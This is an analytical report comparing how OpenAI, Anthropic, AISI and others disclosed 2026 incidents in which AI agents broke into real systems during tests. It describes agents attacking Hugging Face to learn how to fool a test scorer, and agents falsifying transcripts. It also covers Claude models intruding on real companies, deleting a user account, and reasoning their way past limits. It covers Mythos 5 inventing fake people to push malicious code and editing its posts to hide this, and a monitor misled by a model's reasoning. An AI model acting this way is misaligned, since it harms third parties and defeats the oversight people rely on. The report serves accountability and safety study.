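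The biggest change from OpenAI's July account was the motive. OpenAI had written that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. The investigators found that the agents could produce the answers within hours of finding one another, and attacked mainly to learn how to fool the program that scored the test.

The evidence for this comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI model read their transcripts and labelled their reasons for joining, often giving one agent several. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Asked to pick one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. Based on the labels, OpenAI's first explanation looks more incomplete than wrong. Its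 August post still called looking up solutions a "primary driver", although it described the agents' worries about the scorer later in the post.

Forlini called the attack an elaborate cover-up. That is fair as long as readers understand that the investigators found many agents trying to deceive the automated scorer or get past security checks, but only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people.

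Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and by early that day all eleven that the analysis had identified as the main coordinators were gone. The investigators suspected that an outside process had shut the agents down, but they did not find out what it was. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, so its success in ending the attack was probably due to luck as well as competence.

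### What OpenAI left out of scope

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records came from 7 July or later. The investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI wiped the first message board on 6 July, and they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing nothing critical. They could not examine how the agents began cooperating in May or how agents took over more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

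The limits on what the investigators could examine mattered even more. OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June, and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over Artifactory. Both decisions fall within the agreed dates, but the terms excluded the company's safeguards, its investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators therefore had no mandate to ask why staff missed the warnings, although they were best placed to explain it.

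The terms also excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR had earlier proposed that outside investigators study all three. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

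OpenAI had a reasonable case for a narrow inquiry in late July because three people could not have covered everything in two days and its own staff were still working out what had happened. These are reasons to study the remaining questions later, but OpenAI did not announce a second independent inquiry when it published its report.

### Drafts and redactions

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty of these in the report, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model.

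The investigators' report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text notes a redaction. This was a useful protection, because they could not honestly have published the statement if OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let them mention it. But the statement covers only the questions they were allowed to answer.

From 1 August, OpenAI read and commented on successive drafts by the investigators, who made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. OpenAI could therefore take their findings into account in its own report. The investigators did not see that report before publication, so they had no chance to point out where they disagreed with it.

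The investigators' account and OpenAI's still differ on at least one small point. The investigators wrote that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI put the number at 14. They may have counted different things, but they would probably have resolved the difference if each had read the other's draft.

The investigators also admitted in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they worried companies might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They wrote that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their substantive conclusions.

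The investigators disclosed that they were under pressure to soften their report, which few investigators would volunteer. Their candor makes the report more trustworthy, but the pressure makes it less so because readers can't tell which passages were softened. The pressure seems more likely to have affected the tone than the counts of agents and messages. OpenAI didn't need to threaten anyone to create it, because OpenAI alone would decide whether to invite the same people next time.

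### Using AI to read the records

The three investigators could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

The investigators were frank about the problems in their analysis. One early chart left out a large amount of data, and they took some time to notice. The AI they used also reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

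The investigators saw no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but could not rule it out. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. They did not say whether OpenAI would have let them use another company's model. Using one would at least have removed the suspicion that GPT-5.6 Sol was lenient towards copies of itself.

Some findings depend less on the AI's judgment than others. To check that they had the right transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had the AI look for the agent behind each one. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely source for six more. A similar check of OpenAI's earlier selection of about 285 transcripts had found the agents behind only three of 15 messages about Hugging Face. The figures for how many agents took part are therefore fairly reliable, but the breakdown of their motives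 is much less so.

OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so this check would not have revealed the gap if the company had withheld all of both from a group of agents. The investigators saw no sign that it had. The agents had also falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts, apparently as experiments, and the investigators may have missed subtler cases.

### The criticism and the case for the arrangement

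The New York Times criticised the arrangement on 3 September, and US senator Blumenthal (2026) cited its article in a letter to Sam Altman six days later. According to Blumenthal, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms, provided data on only one week and limited other access. This is right in substance, because although the official period was longer than a week, the investigators saw almost nothing from outside 7 to 13 July.

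Blumenthal also had new evidence that the limits mattered. After the investigation, other researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Those researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June and had cut off access to it. Several OpenAI researchers had told METR and Redwood that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, but the terms of the investigation stopped METR and Redwood from investigating whether there was a wider pattern. If OpenAI did know about the German site in June, it left out a relevant case when it described the agents' earlier activity, and its grade for scope should fall from middling to poor.

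The senator's letter is less reliable about the report. It describes agents planning to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys, but in the examples the investigators published, agents gave up their own chance of passing the test so that others could learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's defenders can point out that it invited the investigators back twice. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI could have accepted a report too tentative to embarrass it, but it invited them for a second visit. On 3 August they asked for a broader set of records, and OpenAI replied that collecting it would take too long. When they pointed out in their second draft how much was missing, OpenAI repeated their analysis on a larger sample, estimated that they had only about 30% of the relevant activity, and invited them back to examine a much fuller set.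 Most of the analysis in the published report comes from that third visit.

OpenAI involved the investigators early. One of them recalled in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they started a week before the company's talk at Black Hat. Mowshowitz was disappointed by OpenAI's own report but astonished by theirs, as the title of his *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) suggests. The investigators called the exercise "an excellent precedent", although anyone hoping to be invited again has an incentive to praise it.

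OpenAI deserves credit for the extra access, which made the findings about the agents much stronger. But neither of the later invitations broadened the range of questions under investigation, so the Times's criticism still applies.

### Which of OpenAI's claims the investigation supports

The investigators' findings are relevant to some of the claims in OpenAI's report. However, the investigators did not set out to confirm the report, and their terms did not allow it.

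| OpenAI's claim | What the investigation adds |
|---|---|
| The research model drove the attack | Strong support |
| The agents were trying to pass the test | Good support, mostly from an AI's reading of their reasoning |
| No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face | Good support |
| Leaders did not know about the message board on 5 July | Not examined |
| Current monitoring would have raised an alarm in time | Not examined |
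| The safeguards in OpenAI's products greatly reduce such behaviour | Not examined |
| The incident did not affect customers' data | Not examined |

The third claim depends on the instructions OpenAI gave the agents, which Forlini had criticised the company for withholding. The investigators reported that OpenAI told each agent to use only one specified weakness in its target and warned that other methods would fail. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI encouraged the agents to succeed by any means. But the investigators didn't publish the instructions in full, so outsiders still can't judge the exact wording.

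The investigators thought the filters OpenAI had switched off for the test would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this.

The investigators add little about the damage to Hugging Face. They relied on the two companies' own timelines for some technical details of the break-in, so their agreement with the companies on those points is not independent confirmation. However, they found the proposed change to Hugging Face's private code in the agents' transcripts. This supports OpenAI's account, which went further on this point than Hugging Face's.

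## Anthropic's reports on its models' intrusions during testing

METR later agreed to investigate Anthropic too, because Claude models had broken into outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. So far the public knows about those break-ins mainly from Anthropic's own reports. The first, published on 30 July 2026, described three incidents. Six weeks later Anthropic disclosed a fourth and withdrew its explanation of the first three.

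### The search in July

Anthropic began searching its records on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first notice about Hugging Face. That day, staff saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet and stopped all the company's cybersecurity evaluations. They identified all three incidents on 24 July. On Monday 27 July, Anthropic contacted Irregular, which had built the tests, and tried to notify the three victims. It published its report on 30 July.

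Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude entered a real organisation's systems. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. It attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real and carried on.
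- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner, which leaked credentials that the model used to get further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model couldn't reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

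Anthropic could probably have kept the intrusions secret. The two victims it had reached by 30 July had not noticed them, and it was still trying to reach the third. Its search also helped Irregular's other customers, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known that the test machines were online.

Anthropic reported the incidents quickly but was very slow to detect them. It dated the earliest to April, so the evidence had been in its records for about three months. It said it might have found the problem sooner by checking the machines' connections before the tests, monitoring the tests as they ran, or reading more of the transcripts afterwards.

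Anthropic withheld the victims' names and the exact dates of the break-ins. Withholding the names was reasonable, since these organisations had done nothing to involve themselves and one might not yet have known about the attack. The dates would have been more useful to outsiders, because a company that automatically installs and scans new PyPI packages could have used them to check its logs for the right day. Anthropic gave technical indicators to the PyPI team but did not include them in its report.

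Anthropic also promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI attack within a week, and said it could not yet release the others without exposing the victims. In September it wrote that it was "releasing this transcript publicly", which suggests that publication took about six weeks.

### The first explanation

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test and connects the model to its tools, and alignment is whether a model does what its developers intend, including respecting limits. Anthropic mainly blamed the test's set-up. In its view, Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise.

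The test was badly set up. Claude's instructions incorrectly stated that it had no internet access, and they put no limits on where it could look for the hidden data. Tests like these often contain realistic details, so a realistic target was only weak evidence that the target was real.

But the July report also gave good evidence against this explanation. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real. Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It had also tried to get money for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account and so register with PyPI. Anthropic described these events candidly and conceded that the behaviour was less than ideal, but it was too confident in its interpretation of them.

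Anthropic's account of the operational failure was incomplete too. Anthropic blamed "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" without explaining who had misunderstood what. It said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which left open whose mistake it was but was more generous than Meta's statement a week later that Irregular had made the error.

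The report ended by commending OpenAI for its disclosure and then listing four differences between the two companies' incidents. All four favoured Anthropic.

The first was that Anthropic had found its incidents through a "proactive review" when the victims had noticed nothing. The review was voluntary, but OpenAI's notice had prompted it. The second was that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape, while Claude had used an open connection. This makes Claude look better behaved and Anthropic look more careless, because Claude had no barrier to break through. The third was the operational explanation.

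The fourth was that Anthropic's newest model had stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic warned that three incidents were not a controlled experiment, but still gave the model's stopping as a reason for "cautious optimism". Each of Anthropic's runs involved a single agent, so the company could have made a stronger comparison once METR and Redwood Research had reported how many of OpenAI's agents joined the attack.

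### What Anthropic changed in September

At the end of August, Anthropic began to change its explanation without pointing out that it was doing so. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, which Anthropic later called biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts.

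In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

| Matter | Report of 30 July | Assessment of 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents and runs | Three incidents, six runs | Four incidents, seven runs |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 |
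| Time the malicious package was available | Roughly one hour | About 90 minutes, corrected the next day to less than an hour |
| Systems that ran the package | 15, including one security company's scanner | 15, all thought to belong to security companies |
| Damage by Opus 4.7 | Credentials taken, several hundred rows of data reached | Also users' email addresses and chat histories taken, and a user account deleted |
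| Main explanation | Operational failure | Operational failure, and misconduct by the models |

The longer figure for how long the package was exposed was a mistake, which Anthropic corrected on 10 September in a dated note that gave both the old and new figures. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* still gives the old figure of 90 minutes. In its note, Anthropic also said that the research model had tried to enter several neighbouring systems but got into only one. A heading and a chart in the assessment still refer to more than one.

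The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the task impossible. It tried to abandon the task with a command meant for that purpose, but an error in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it found an outside organisation's machine, took administrator access with a password stored in a file, changed the system's settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its text allowance.

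Anthropic said it missed this case in July because it had relied on an AI agent to do the searching so that it could publish quickly. The agent overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering records for METR, before the independent investigation had properly begun.

The figure of 141,006 runs was more reassuring in July than it should have been. Anthropic had said that Claude could have reached the internet in those runs, but had not explained how it selected them or warned that there might be others. One sentence about the selection method would have been enough to prevent the false reassurance.

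After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for traces of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". That wording does not rule out less serious cases, and Anthropic did not publish a number for them.

Using Claude to look for misconduct by Claude raises the same worry as using GPT-5.6 Sol to read OpenAI's records. Anthropic reported that one of its monitors would probably have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the whole environment as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with access to that reasoning and about 50% without it. The larger search did find the PyPI attack again, so it did not fully share this weakness, but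 it could have missed a similar case.

Anthropic was also less precise about dates than it had been in July, and did not publish the day it discovered the fourth incident or the day it told the victim. Its post of 31 August referred only to the three incidents in the July report. If staff already knew about the fourth, Anthropic published a long account of its repairs while leaving out a victim. It may have been waiting to notify the organisation first, or may not have finished checking the transcripts.

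The July report also omitted the deletion of someone's account on a live service, which is a different kind of harm from reading data. In September, Anthropic didn't identify the deletion as a change from the July report, and even referred readers to that report for "a more complete description" of the first three incidents. Staff may have missed the deletion in July because the transcript contained more than 2,000 actions.

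The model also found that others had already entered the same company's system and left user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com". Anthropic suspected that the intruders were other AI agents. Anthropic's other three runs are the most likely source, but Meta's and Google's models had also confused a real company with a fictional one, so all three developers' models could have entered the same company. None of the developers has named its victim, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

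### How Anthropic tested its own explanation

In July, Anthropic relied mostly on the Claude models' written reasoning, which described their surroundings as simulated. In September, it tested whether those statements reliably indicated why the models acted as they did.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet by taking each result the model had received during the PyPI attack and showing it, on its own, to a separate copy of the model. These copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It could evidently read the evidence correctly, but rarely did so while pursuing the task.

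Another test, called resampling, restarts a model from a chosen point in an old transcript after researchers have edited what came before. Anthropic added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate information, just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often. The model abandoned its original route in every replay only when Anthropic inserted a line telling it outright that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, it sometimes looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

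This result is hard to reconcile with the July explanation. If a false belief had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely.

Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often (27% versus 13%) when researchers told it that its answer was a private note its operators would not read. Anthropic also looked for signs of hidden doubts in the model's internal activity and described the evidence it found as weak.

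The research model decided to stop in the original run, but when Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from the point where the model had recognised a real company, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic acknowledged that the original outcome may have been lucky. A model with a small chance of stopping at each step might still stop eventually, but that is little reason for optimism about future intrusions.

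Opus 4.7 behaved differently. Making its target look more real had no effect, because it had already identified the target as real but assumed it had permission. When Anthropic added a notice forbidding access, the share of replays in which the model touched the site fell from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Better instructions might well have prevented this incident, so the operational explanation is more plausible for Opus 4.7 than for Mythos 5.

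Anthropic was open about the weaknesses of these experiments. AI models classified most of the results, and staff could not check them all. Edited transcripts are imperfect copies of the original tests. But several methods pointed to the same conclusion, and Anthropic had little reason to design them to make Mythos 5 look bad.

Anthropic's most damaging admission was about how it trained Mythos 5. It had made two versions, only one of which had practised on tasks that researchers had deliberately made impossible. In these exercises, the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure without trying to cheat. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now believes that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.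 In a later comparison, a version trained on a wider range of such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Publishing this choice was about as candid as a report on root causes can be, because no outsider could have discovered it and it shows Anthropic preferring the more pleasant product over the slightly safer one. Anthropic's excuses included doubts about the quality of the exercises and the fact that the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. It also emphasised that it had not found a single root cause.

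Anthropic was less even-handed when it compared its models. In a simulated exercise based partly on these incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Anthropic presented this as an improvement, but its own chart shows rates of 21% and 22% for the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The newer models therefore improved on Mythos 5, which did exceptionally badly, but apparently not on the models before it. Some of the difference between the newer models and those older ones may be due to chance. Elsewhere in the assessment, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, at 59%, although the accompanying chart shows 70% for Sonnet 4.6.

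### Candour and misjudgement

noze thought the best thing about the September assessment was that a company had redone its own work and published a result that contradicted it. That is right. By September most people had moved on to OpenAI's much larger incident, and Anthropic could have left its July explanation alone. It chose to tell readers that its models had behaved worse than it had claimed, and that it had missed a victim.

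The July explanation was still a misjudgement, and Anthropic could have avoided it. The company blamed its desire to publish quickly. That is a good excuse for an incomplete search, but Anthropic did not have to decide within six days whether the models or the set-up were more to blame. It could have described the events and left the question open, as Hugging Face did when it did not know which model had attacked it. The explanation also suited a company that sells its models partly on their good behaviour, but it is hard to infer intent from that, because Anthropic published the facts that made the explanation doubtful.

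Anthropic had promised to update its July page if details changed. The page carries a correction dated 3 August about the name of the test OpenAI had been running, but does not appear to mention the fourth incident or the withdrawn explanation. Microsoft made a similar mistake with its page about the stolen signing key, which it left uncorrected for longer.

| Incident | Start | First notice | Speed | Technical detail | Root cause | Scope |
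|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three intrusions by Claude models | April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Good | Middling | Good | Good |
| Intrusion by an early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | 9 September 2026 | Middling | Middling | Middling | Middling |

The reports fall short of the top grade for technical detail because they omit the dates and indicators, although the published transcript lets specialists follow one attack action by action. The scope grade for the first three incidents is slightly generous, given how late the deleted account became known. The speed grade for the fourth incident is a guess because no detection date is available. Anthropic called its assessment of that incident preliminary.

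### One incident, two accounts

Two days before Anthropic's July report, Mythos 5 caused an incident during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within about an hour, and AISI published its account seven days later, on 4 August.

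According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, then invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

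AISI was franker than most companies about its own part. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It said this risk had been acceptable with earlier models, but admitted that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was watching the runs live, so an agent that began misbehaving on 25 July went unnoticed until 28 July. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to think that it could not solve the task within the rules, but AISI noted that the agent sometimes misbehaved even when it had everything it needed.

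iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI had also searched around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. Like Anthropic, it looked for cases beyond the one that had set off an alarm.

AISI's headline figure understates how often Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. AISI found such actions in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, but those runs covered seven models. Nine of the ten were by Mythos 5 and one was by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 therefore took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of its 43 runs, compared with about 3% of Sol's 35.

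In a brief first response quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said the incident underscored the need for "a broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely. Like its July report, the response drew attention to how people run tests.

It is unclear when AISI told Anthropic. If AISI did so before 30 July, Anthropic already knew that Mythos 5 had deceived real people when Anthropic published its "cautious optimism", though it may have felt that AISI should announce the incident.

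Anthropic's September assessment has a more definite problem. It reassured readers that, in the four incidents it covered, Claude had never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence of its actions. Five weeks earlier, AISI had reported both kinds of behaviour in its own test. Besides the edited posts, one agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with others, and later agents had found and used the accounts it left behind. Anthropic did state that it had excluded AISI's incident, so the reassurance was accurate, but readers who wanted to know what Mythos 5 could do needed to hear about AISI's findings too.

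Both organisations published again on 23 October, each putting more weight on the model's conduct than it had in August. AISI's technical study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), reran the exercise in simulation. It found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated, and often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The study found similar but less pronounced results in other developers' models.

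Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed the figure of nine out of 43 runs and said the actions had "impacted real people and organizations". According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". This was a considerable change from August, when Anthropic had talked about how to run tests safely.

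The agreement between the two accounts makes them somewhat more credible, because it would have suited Anthropic to blame a faulty test and AISI to blame a badly behaved model. Instead, AISI admitted its design errors at the start, and Anthropic eventually condemned its model more strongly than AISI had in August. The accounts were not entirely independent, however, because the two organisations coordinated publication and AISI needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models.

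XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the two disagreed about whether newer Claude models behaved better because of improved training or because they more often realised that they were being tested. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first explanation. Its own September results do not rule out the second, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had stated that the environment was simulated. A model that behaves well only when it thinks the victims are real becomes unsafe when it mistakes real victims for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did.

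AISI's wording about harm also became firmer. In August it wrote that its investigations had "not evidenced" any real-world harm, which properly reflected the limits of what it knew. In October AISI (2026) wrote that "no real-world harm was caused". AISI may have completed its checks in the meantime, but the later statement needs more evidence. That statement is also true only if harm excludes the time lost by a volunteer maintainer whom several invented people had pestered to approve malicious code.

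### METR's investigation

As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its investigation of Anthropic's four incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic mentioned talks with METR. It was still planning the review on 31 August and announced a signed agreement on 9 September. The agreement had an initial term of eight weeks, which the two could extend. If the term began around the time of the announcement, it would have ended in early November.

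The terms look better than those OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research in July. Anthropic says that METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and that employees may share confidential information with METR. A review this broad should take longer than six days of visits, so the delay is not suspicious in itself. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review its incident, and that review does not seem to have appeared either.

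METR has in the meantime published other work about Anthropic that could easily be mistaken for the missing investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a general risk report, using only that document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

The other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives more cause for concern. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions and share its main conclusions. When Anthropic described the agreement about the incidents in September, it promised METR wide access and as much time as it needed, but did not say how much of its findings METR could publish.

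## The reports compared on speed, detail, cause and scope

AI companies usually announce an incident soon after they learn of it, but they often understate how far it went in their first account. The table covers 20 cases. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face appears twice because two companies reported on it. "No update" means that the company published nothing more on the point, so nobody can tell whether its first account was complete. Where a company gave only the month, the table gives a range of days.

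| Incident | Who revealed it first | Days from start to first notice | Days from detection to first notice | Full report | Scope later grew | Cause later changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT bug | Users | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Added to |
| OpenAI: staff forum intrusion | Press | Over 430 | Over 430 | No | No update | Never given |
| OpenAI: Mixpanel breach | OpenAI | 17 or more | Unknown | No | Yes | No |
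| OpenAI: Axios compromise | OpenAI | 10 | Unknown | No | No update | No update |
| OpenAI: TanStack attack | OpenAI | 2 | Up to 2 | No | No update | No update |
| OpenAI: intrusion into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Added to |
| DeepSeek: open database | Researchers | No known notice | No known notice | None known | Never given | Never given |
| xAI: altered Grok prompt | Users | 1 | Up to 1 | No | No update | No update |
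| Meta: model's intrusion | Press | Unknown | Unknown | No | No update | No update |
| Google: Gemini's intrusions | Press | 110–140 | About 50 | No | No update | No update |
| Anthropic: three bugs in Claude | Users | 35 | 7 or more | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic: espionage campaign | Anthropic | Unknown | About 60 | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic: Claude Code's decline | Users | 50 | 20 or more | Yes | No update | No update |
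| Anthropic: Mythos draft leak | Press | Unknown | 0 | No | No update | No update |
| Anthropic: Claude Code source leak | Users | 0 | 0 | No | No update | No update |
| Anthropic: unauthorised use of Mythos | Press | Up to 20 | Unknown | None known | No update | No update |
| Anthropic: first three intrusions | Anthropic | 91–120 | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic: fourth intrusion | Anthropic | 221–251 | Unknown | Preliminary | No update | No update |
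| Hugging Face: access to Spaces secrets | Hugging Face | Unknown | Up to 4 | No | No update | Never given |
| Hugging Face: July 2026 intrusion | Hugging Face | 5 | Up to 5 | Yes | Yes | Corrected |

### Speed

In nine of the 20 cases, the company told the public within a week of detecting the incident. In four others it took more than two weeks, and most of the rest cannot be timed because the company never published the detection date.

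The nine quick cases slightly overstate the companies' willingness to disclose. In five of them, users, journalists or the victim had already made the incident public, so the company could hardly stay silent. The zeros for Anthropic's two leaks mean only that a spokesperson answered reporters the same day. The other four cases are better evidence of willingness to disclose: both of Hugging Face's notices, OpenAI's notice on the TanStack attack, and Anthropic's report on its first three intrusions.

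Counting from the start of an incident makes some companies, but not all, look much slower. In seven cases, the public still learned of the incident within ten days of its start. Five of the seven waits known to exceed a month involved either faults in Claude's answers or intrusions by models during tests, and in all five the company's own checks had missed the problem.

Companies often take a while to notice human intruders too, and Mandiant reported a median of 14 days for 2025. Anthropic took at least 84 days to notice the earliest of its first three intrusions, even though Claude's actions were in Anthropic's own records, whereas human intruders usually try to hide. As the law firm Lowenstein Sandler pointed out, logs don't help a company catch an intrusion in time if no one queries them.

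The length of a delay sometimes depends on which event is chosen as the start. The table gives OpenAI ten days for the Hugging Face intrusion, counted from the break-in on 11 July. But OpenAI's report also describes an agent using an exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May, and other agents using six more on 26 May to create a repository there. OpenAI found no evidence linking the 26 May activity to the July break-in. Counting from 13 May instead would give 69 days. Neither company's first notice gave the date of the attack, so until Hugging Face published its timeline in late July, readers couldn't calculate even the ten-day delay.

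The best security reports come out faster than those from the AI companies. Cloudflare explained its 2025 outage on the day it happened, and TanStack did the same after the attack on its packages. But the AI companies compare well with more ordinary practice. Okta took four days from detection to its public notice, and Cloudflare took 70 days to report its 2023 intrusion.

Seven of the AI companies' notices came within four days of detection. The US also gives listed companies four days to report material cyber events, according to *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025). The paper points out that the rule did not cover OpenAI or Anthropic, which were private. The deadline is more lenient than it sounds because it runs from the day the company decides that the event is material. Meta and Google's parent company are listed, but neither company's test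 incident was obviously large enough to matter to its investors.

The AI companies were also mostly faster than one of the organisations that investigates them. On 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from March and May. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up substantial charges. In the second, attackers probed METR's systems but failed to reach internal data. METR had less reason to hurry, because it believed the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive.

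### Technical detail

Five accounts received the top grade for technical detail: OpenAI's on the ChatGPT bug, Anthropic's two on Claude's poor answers, and both companies' full reports on the Hugging Face intrusion. Eight received the bottom grade.

In these cases, companies did not describe attacks on them more fully than their own mistakes. In six cases, someone attacked the company or one of its suppliers. Only Hugging Face's account of July 2026 earned the top grade, and three of the other five earned the lowest. The ChatGPT bug and the two declines in Claude were the companies' own mistakes, and the companies gave excellent explanations of all three. Engineers could explain those faults without helping an attacker. Leaks were usually mistakes too, but neither Anthropic nor DeepSeek is known to have explained theirs in detail.

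The kind of incident explains less of the difference between reports when a model breaks into another organisation. Anthropic, Meta and Google all had models that reached real companies during tests run by Irregular, but only Anthropic published a detailed account. The incidents were similar enough that the difference in detail probably reflects how much each company was willing to publish.

Even a company that eventually explains an incident well may say little at first. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) listed questions that OpenAI's first notice had left open: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had received, how long detection took and whether anything similar had happened before. Five weeks later, OpenAI had answered most of them but still had not published the instructions. In 12 of the 20 cases,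 no full report is known to have followed, so questions like these remain open.

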